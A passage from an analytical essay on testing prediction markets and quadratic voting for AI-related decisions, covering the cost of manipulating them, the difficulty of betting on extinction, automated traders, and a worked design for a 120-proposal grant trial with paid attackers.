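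An attack on a mechanism is worthwhile when changing the decision is worth more to the attacker than it costs. More precisely:

P × V > C

V is what the attacker would gain from the other decision, P is how much the attack raises the chance of that decision, and C is the attack's expected cost, including trading losses and the risk of punishment.

Suppose a fund owns $100 million of Anthropic shares and believes that a delay would raise their price by 8%, about as much as they rose on the day of the announcement. The delay would be worth $8 million to the fund. Suppose also that raising one market price from 0.4 to 0.6 is certain to change the decision. With the largest automated market maker considered earlier, the fund would expect to lose about $8,100 by raising the price that much. Even if other traders corrected the price each time, the fund could raise it again more than 900 times before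 its losses reached $8 million.

To make a single push unprofitable, the sponsor would need a market maker about a thousand times larger and would risk losing about $68 million. Other traders would help, because they could profit from correcting a false price in such a large market. But they would need to be confident that the price was false, and the people best placed to judge that are Anthropic employees.

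The fund is only one of several possible attackers, none of whom needs to make a profit in the market itself. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival might therefore pay a lot to keep Anthropic waiting longer, while a chip supplier might want the run to start at once.

In a pilot, V is usually tiny. If the choice between two student projects is worth $50 to someone, and moving the price costs $81, nobody who is after money will attack. A hundred such decisions without manipulation would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of manipulation at about 3%, but only for decisions worth $50. If V rises to $8 million and C stays the same, the chance of an attack may go from almost nothing to near certainty. The pilot's record can't show whether the mechanism is very easy or very hard to manipulate, because we should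 expect no attacks at $50 in either case.

A pilot can measure C by recording how much it costs to move a price or recruit a voter. Researchers can estimate V without a pilot by listing who would gain from the decision and by how much.

### Bets that nobody can collect

Prediction markets give traders no financial reason to study the risk of human extinction, one of the worst outcomes people fear from AI. Suppose a contract pays $100 if humanity dies out by 2040. Someone who puts the chance at 10% would normally value it at $10, but the contract is worth nothing to them because they won't be alive to spend the $100 if humanity does die out. If a contract instead pays $100 if humanity survives, an optimist and a pessimist should both value it at $100, less interest, because money is only of use to them if humanity survives.

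Lesser catastrophes cause a milder version of the same problem, since a trader who correctly predicts that the banking system will collapse may have trouble getting paid.

One way around this is for a sceptic to give the pessimist $100 today, and for the pessimist to repay a larger sum in ten years if everyone is still here. At 4% interest, $100 would grow to $148. A pessimist who sees a 20% chance of extinction should be willing to promise up to $185, because there is a 20% chance of never having to repay it. A sceptic who sees no chance of extinction, but a 10% chance that the pessimist will default, should ask for at least $164. They can agree on any amount in between. An observer who sees them agree on $170 can't tell how much of the extra $22 is for the risk of extinction and how much is for the risk of default.

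Another substitute rewards forecasters for matching the estimate of a second expert panel. Forecasters can be scored soon, without waiting for a catastrophe. But a forecaster who has good private reasons to believe the probability is 15%, and expects the panel to say 5%, scores best by saying 5%. The method rewards predicting expert opinion, which is useful only to the extent that the experts are right.

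Markets on nearer-term indicators are more promising. Traders can collect on bets about whether someone will steal a model's weights by 2028, or whether an outside evaluator will find that a model can copy itself to other computers. These events matter in their own right, but it is hard to infer the risk of catastrophe from them. Suppose a market puts the chance of a serious loss-of-control incident at 30%. If one such incident in a hundred would lead to extinction, this route adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk. If one in five would, it adds 6 points. Most of the disagreement is about how likely an incident is to lead to extinction, which the market doesn't estimate. The market also leaves out any disaster that comes without warning.

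Chandra and colleagues were right to exclude catastrophic harms from their licensing scheme, and the same limit makes sense for markets. A market on thefts or incidents could still give a regulator useful warning, as long as nobody treats its price as the probability of extinction.

### When the participants are programs

Nearly all the evidence from laboratories and pilots concerns people, and the organisers generally treated automated participants as cheats to remove. Removing them may not remain practical. Companies such as Dan Schwarz's already sell forecasts made by AI. Lifland and colleagues report METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. AI that can do a useful share of an AI company's research can probably read a market's rules and place a bet.

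Automated traders that are cheap to run would correct small pricing errors that people in small markets leave alone. Hardly anyone will spend ten minutes correcting a price on Manifold to gain ten cents, but a program that can check the price for a cent could do it at a profit. Pilots with human traders may therefore make these markets look slower to correct errors than they would be with automated traders.

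AI trading programs may also make the crowd look more diverse than it is. If 1,000 programs run on the same AI model and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to about 1.1 independent forecasters. They could trade heavily and agree closely on prices while all making the same mistake. In the training-delay case, some of the programs might run on Anthropic's own models. Anthropic would then be the subject of the market, its main source of information and the developer of the models behind some of its traders.

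Voting is more exposed, because an extra voter adds votes even if it knows nothing. In the earlier example of a park that won by 800 quadratic votes to 700, eleven fake voters who each spent 100 credits against it would have reversed the result. Optimism and Gitcoin found thousands of suspicious accounts at a time when running a fake account still took some effort. Fake voters that can hold a conversation and explain their preferences would be harder to spot, particularly in a panel like the one on political videos, where people took part through a chat window.

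Findings about human habits may not carry over to automated participants. A program might not have the optimistic bias of Google's employees, but it could have others that nobody has looked for. An organisation that expects many automated participants can still use a human pilot to check whether its rules are clear and its software runs, but it would have to retest accuracy and resistance to manipulation with programs taking part.

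### Decisions that are small and frequent

Supporters of these mechanisms can answer most of this by pointing out that very few decisions about AI resemble the training delay. People who work on AI safety constantly decide which grant to make, which research project to staff and which test to run on a model next. These decisions are small and often reversible, and many have results within months.

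For such decisions, a pilot can be almost identical to full use. A team that chooses three safety tests a week could assign each choice at random to a market or to its manager, and would take 42 weeks to reach the 126 decisions needed to detect a large improvement. Everyone involved works for the company, so secrecy is less of an obstacle, and the manager already has the authority to carry out the result. Few outsiders would gain enough to make an attack worthwhile. Geodesic's contest was close to this, since it used the markets to choose projects that Geodesic would actually run.

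The reply has limits. Many small decisions can add up to a large mistake if they all use the same flawed measure, such as Geodesic's, which rewarded attention. A market that pays for the number of faults found might steer a team towards tests that reveal many minor faults and away from the one that would reveal a dangerous fault once in five years, even though each decision would look fine by itself. Some grants are also large enough that people fight over them, as happened at Gitcoin.

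Some questions about the training delay are also small and checkable. Anthropic's staff could forecast whether the security work will be finished by mid-January, or whether an outside team hired to break in will succeed. These questions would be resolved within weeks and resemble the project deadlines that Google's employees bet on for years. Amodei could use the answers when deciding whether to wait longer, but he would still have to decide how much added safety would justify another month of delay.

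## How to design a pilot that tests full-scale conditions

Small, frequent decisions about AI, such as which grants to make, suit a trial. But the trial can mislead if the participants are all enthusiasts, little money is at stake and the mechanism's inventor is there to fix every problem. The economist John List recommends designing the first trial around the conditions expected at full scale.

### Option C

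Most trials compare group A, which carries on as before, with group B, which gets the new programme, usually in its best possible form. John List would add option C, the version that would exist at full scale. In VoxDev's *Scaling policy ideas in developing countries* (2025), he discusses a programme of home visits meant to change parents' beliefs about how small children develop. A country with millions of families couldn't staff it with excellent visitors alone, so the first trial should include visitors of the quality the country could hire.

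*Will It Scale?*, by Al-Ubaydli and List in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a preschool that List and his colleagues started in Chicago. They recruited the sort of teachers who would normally work in that district. A few were outstanding, so the researchers could also see how well the curriculum worked with the best teachers.

List argues for testing full-scale conditions from the start mainly because the causes of failure are often easy to predict. For example, Opower and Honeywell introduced a smart thermostat that was supposed to save a lot of energy, but it didn't because most customers undid the energy-saving settings. The engineers could have discovered this by testing the thermostat with the settings customers chose. List (2026), in *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs*, presents a mathematical model of the argument in which a government that extrapolates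 from best-case trials consistently expects too much.

Some failures appear only when a programme reaches a large share of a market. In a small experiment in Seattle, Uber customers who got a $5 coupon took enough extra rides to pay for the discount. When the company extended the offer, there were too few drivers, so fares and waiting times rose and demand fell. To detect this in a pilot, Uber would have had to give coupons to nearly everyone in one area and compare it with an area without coupons, since adding a few hundred more customers to the experiment would not have revealed the problem.

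Option C costs more money and reduces statistical power. Dividing 126 decisions among three groups instead of two raises the smallest difference an organisation can reliably detect from 0.5 to about 0.61 standard deviations. If the best-case version improves decisions by 0.5 standard deviations and the full-scale version improves them by 0.25, the organisation needs about 250 decisions in each group to tell the two versions apart.

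An organisation that can run only two groups should usually leave out the best-case version. It would then learn whether the version it would really use works better than its current procedure. But if that version failed, the organisation wouldn't know whether the idea was flawed or staff had carried it out badly.

### Full-scale conditions for a market or a vote

For a governance mechanism, option C means changing the features of a pilot that make it unusually easy.

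| Feature | Typical pilot | Version to test |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Small prizes throughout | Much larger prizes for a random half of the decisions |
| Group size | Whoever signs up | 20 people on some decisions and 200 on others, chosen at random |
| Operators | The designers | Ordinary staff with a day's training |
| Opponents | None | A separate team that earns money by changing the result |
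| Measure and comparison | Open to change after the results | Published before the trial starts |

Varying the stakes and group size within one trial shows whether behaviour changes with them. If traders correct errors faster when prizes rise from $50 to $5,000, the organisers have some basis for predicting what would happen at $50,000. They would have much less basis for predicting it at $8 million, because a prize that large might attract different people.

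Organisers should also run the mechanism beside the existing procedure before letting it decide anything. A committee could choose grants as usual while traders bet on the same proposals. This exposes software faults and badly worded questions at little risk, and shows how often the two methods disagree. But it can't show how people would act if the market made the decisions, and the selection problem may distort the prices. The next stage therefore has to be binding for at least some decisions, with a few made at random so that the organisers can see how options the market would have rejected turn out.

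Lawyers should review the plan before the pilot starts, because a court can change the mechanism, as one did when it ended Colorado's anonymous ballots. A market may also raise questions about gambling law if it uses real money, and about confidentiality if it covers unpublished research.

### Paying people to attack

Few people will attack a pilot if they have nothing to gain, so organisers have to pay someone to try, as Plott's team did before the spectrum auctions. The payment terms can determine what the attackers find.

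In earlier laboratory tests, manipulators lost their own money when they pushed a price the wrong way. They also shared an aim, so each did better by leaving the expensive trades to the others. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) removed both obstacles to manipulation. Eight traders bet on which of two events would occur, each with a clue that had a two-thirds chance of being right. Forecasters watched the trading and invested according to how likely they thought each event was. In 16 of one session's 20 rounds, a well-funded manipulator who knew the truth also traded, and earned money only when the forecasters invested wrongly.

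In Deck and colleagues' experiment, the manipulators destroyed the market's ability to combine information and misled the forecasters. An observer could still have learned something from offers that no one had yet accepted, but there are no such offers where an automated market maker takes every trade. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind and deliberately favoured the manipulators, so they showed that a determined attack can work but didn't measure how often it would.

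Some attackers may only want to profit from the market itself. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. Traders put the chance of finishing on time at 60% with developer A and 80% with developer B. One trader thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. Trading honestly on B would gain him nothing, but if he pushes B's price below 70 cents and buys A until its price reaches 70 cents, the manager hires A. He then expects a profit on A, and the manager refunds his trades on B.

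In one set of online experiments, people manipulated the market when they traded alone and the higher price settled the decision, but not when a second trader was present. Theorists recommend leaving the choice partly to chance as a defence, but this rule led to more wrong decisions. The effect of a second trader is reassuring about people who want only trading profits. However, participants earned about $2.50 each and had no stake in the decision itself, whereas a grant applicant has much more to gain.

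Announcing an attack can also do harm. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* describes an experiment in which managers relied too little on market prices when they merely suspected manipulation, and chose worse policies as a result. Organisers of an advisory market should therefore attack randomly selected questions and check whether officials also ignore the prices on the other questions.

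Attack tests can be inexpensive. Before placing any bets, Rasooly and Rozzi calculated that they needed 849 markets for a 90% chance of detecting a 3-point gap in prices after a week, and published their plan. The bets in their main experiment cost roughly $1,100 or less, since they bet in about two-thirds of the markets and spent at most about $2 in each.

### A trial with 120 grant proposals

Suppose an AI safety funder has 120 comparable proposals that have passed a check for safety and eligibility. Each asks for $50,000, and the funder can afford 60 grants. A committee has always made the choice, and the funder wants to know whether a conditional market would do it better. After a legal review and a practice run, the trial could work as follows:

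1. Staff sort the proposals into 60 pairs on similar subjects. A coin toss sends one of each pair to the committee and the other to the market.
2. The committee scores all 120 proposals, but seals its scores for the market's 60.
3. For four weeks, 200 traders with $250 each bet on how well each of the market's 60 projects would do with a grant. The average price over the last five days determines the ranking.
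4. The funder draws six proposals from each side and funds them by lottery. Each side then funds its 24 highest-ranked remaining proposals.
5. A year later, three outside reviewers score every funded project from 0 to 100 without knowing how the funder chose it. Contracts pay one cent per point, and the funder refunds all trades on projects without grants.

The reviewers follow a scoring guide that the funder publishes at the start. The committee has to know the guide too, or the market could win just because its traders knew how the reviewers would score. A year is too short to tell whether research has made AI safer, so the trial compares the two methods only on what reviewers can judge within that time.

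Of the 120 proposals, only 24 on each side can be used to compare the two methods, because projects without grants produce no results and the lottery winners don't test either method. That total of 48 is well below the 126 needed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the funder can reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points or more. Even a perfect ranking would beat a lottery by only about 18 points, because half of the proposals get funded either way.

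A realistic difference would be far smaller. If the committee's scores correlate with the results at 0.3 and the market's prices correlate with them at 0.5, the market's projects will score about 3.6 points higher on average. Detecting that difference takes about 500 chosen projects on each side, or 21 rounds of the trial. A single round has about a 9% chance of producing a statistically significant difference, which would have to be at least 11 points, three times the true difference.

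One round can still show whether an applicant could buy a grant. The funder hires a team of attackers and randomly assigns it 12 of the market's 60 proposals as clients. The team can spend up to $5,000 on each client, doesn't have to repay trading losses, and earns $2,000 for each client that gets a grant. The budget is realistic because an applicant who could raise the chance of a $50,000 grant by ten percentage points would gain $5,000 on average. The team may open extra accounts and argue for its clients, but it may not break the law or harass applicants.

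If the attack has no effect, about six of the 12 clients will get grants, and the chance of ten or more getting them is about 1%. If the attack gives each client a 90% chance of a grant, the chance of at least ten getting one is 89%. To vary the stakes, the funder sets the liquidity parameter at $100 in half of the markets and $1,000 in the other half, so pushing a price from 0.4 to 0.6 costs $41 in the first half and $405 in the second. Six clients in each half are too few to compare success rates, but the price changes should show whether the attack moves prices less in the $1,000 markets.

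The lottery awards 12 of the 60 grants, or 20%. About half of its winners will be projects that the committee or market would have rejected, and funding them is the only way to learn how such projects turn out. The lottery also gives every proposal at least a 10% chance of a grant, so traders can't push down a proposal's price and be certain of a refund. If the committee's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the results, each lottery grant lowers the total score by about 3 points. That loss is small, but 12 winners are too few for a useful average, so the funder will need to run several rounds.

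The trial would cost at most about $211,000 on top of the $3 million in grants: $84,000 for the attackers, $54,000 for reviewers at $300 a report, $50,000 for the traders' accounts and $23,000 for the market maker's losses.

The funder should stop a round immediately if confidential research leaks or someone starts harassing applicants, and let the committee make the remaining decisions. The funder should compare the two methods' scores only once, after five rounds. If it checked after every round and stopped at the first significant difference, its false-positive rate would rise from 5% to about 14%. Five rounds can reliably detect a difference of about 7 points, so a funder that wouldn't switch methods for a smaller difference has no reason to run more.

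| Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| Staff can't run the market, or reviewers can't agree on scores | Fixing the fault and repeating the round |
| At least ten of the 12 clients get grants | Returning the decisions to the committee until the market survives a new attack |
| Nine or fewer clients get grants | Another round with a different team, since this one may have been unskilled |
| On the 48 proposals without attackers, the committee and market share at least 22 of their top 24 | Keeping the cheaper method, because the other adds little |
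| The market leads by more than 5 points after five rounds | Using it for similar grants, while expecting a smaller advantage |
| The committee leads by more than 5 points after five rounds | Dropping the market for these grants |
| The difference is smaller than 5 points after five rounds | Choosing by cost, without claiming that the methods are equally good |

None of these results would justify using a market to decide whether to release an AI model.

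### Asking forecasters what the trial will find

The sample size depends on how large an effect the funder expects, and overestimating the effect makes the trial too small. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with how the effect varies from case to case and calculating the average from that. If the market and committee would agree on 80% of proposals and the market's choices are 10 points better on the rest, the average improvement is only 2 points.

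The funder could also ask other people to predict the result. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for the first 100 projects on a website where researchers collect predictions of their own findings. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was quite informative about the true effect. Academics did slightly better than others, though expertise in the particular field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

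In a social media thread about the paper, Vivalt advised people who collect forecasts to cut the predicted effects by about half. If forecasters expect the market to win by 8 points, the funder seems to need about 98 chosen projects on each side to test for that effect, but about 390 if it plans for 4 points. A later version of DellaVigna and Vivalt's paper also gives more weight to forecasters with a good record. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform, combining even a small number of forecasts helps.

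But forecasters can share the same mistake. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes a study in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world. Economists predicted that people would return 69% of wallets with no money, 69% of those with $13 and 66% of those with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists missed that people returned more wallets when there was more money inside.

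Evans and colleagues reviewed 104 papers that used such forecasts. Predictions of whether a study would replicate had a correlation with the outcome of 0.54 for markets and 0.47 for surveys. Forecasts this accurate can help a funder decide which version of a mechanism to try first, but they can't replace the trial. The funder should also publish the forecasts before the results come in, so that nobody can later falsely claim to have expected the results.

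### Rehearsing with simulated participants

Researchers can also look for faults in the instructions by running a trial in an afternoon with language models as participants. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a published study into a program that simulated participants can complete. Twelve social scientists tried it on studies they knew well and reviewed 98 places where the tool flagged a possible problem, such as missing or conflicting information. They valued it for planning studies but stressed that simulated results can't substitute for evidence from people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) also uses simulations to test a study's materials before giving them to people.

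Simulated participants match people best on broad averages. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) cites large comparisons in which simulated and human treatment effects corresponded closely. It also cites studies in which the models' responses varied too little, got the size of effects wrong and missed differences between groups of people. Too little variation is a particular problem for planning a pilot's sample size. If simulated scores have half the standard deviation of real ones, a funder who relies on them will calculate a sample only a quarter of the size it needs.

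Language models imitate people less well when participants react to one another over time. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 12 models through group games with known human results. In one game, four players repeatedly choose how many points to put into a shared pool. People typically give about half their points at first and then give less. Eight of the 11 models with results for this game started at about the human level, but none ended there. In another game, reversing the order of two listed actions reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

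Bin Tareaf also changed the incentives in a bargaining game. Players who rejected an offer would now get 40 points, so they should have turned down anything lower. Only one of the 12 models, the only one trained to reason, used the right cutoff. All 12 were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the leading models may respond to incentives much better. But a model that always follows incentives would also be a poor stand-in for Google's optimistic engineers or for grant applicants who distrust the rules.

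*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models can't simulate people in situations that differ too much from their training data, and an unfamiliar voting rule could easily be one. It is safer to use simulated participants only to find confusing ballots, broken software and obvious ways to cheat, and then to test with people whether anyone cheats. AI traders that would take part at full scale are real participants, so the pilot should include them.

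### When a cheap pilot is enough

A group of volunteers that wants to try quadratic voting can't spend $211,000 on a trial. If funders and journals expected every pilot to have attackers, outside reviewers and five rounds, many useful experiments would never happen. Al-Ubaydli and List admit that the expense of option C may favour famous professors at elite institutions, because officials approving a costly trial feel safer choosing a well-known name. Requiring demanding designs can also protect existing procedures such as committees, most of which have never had to pass such a test.

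The evidence a pilot needs depends on the claim being made and the harm that would result if the claim were wrong. A research group that ranks its own seminar topics by quadratic voting needs only a working ballot. A community that says its members understood the rules can check this with a short quiz. Someone who claims that a market resists manipulation needs to pay people to try to manipulate it, and someone who claims that it chooses better grants than a committee needs hundreds of grants to compare. Several funders could share the cost of that comparison by using the same scoring guide and combining their results.

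Cheap pilots should usually come first, because hiring attackers for a market is pointless if nobody can settle its questions. But organisers who set out to test their software may later cite the same pilot as proof that the mechanism leads to better decisions. They can guard against this by publishing the claim they mean to test before the pilot starts.
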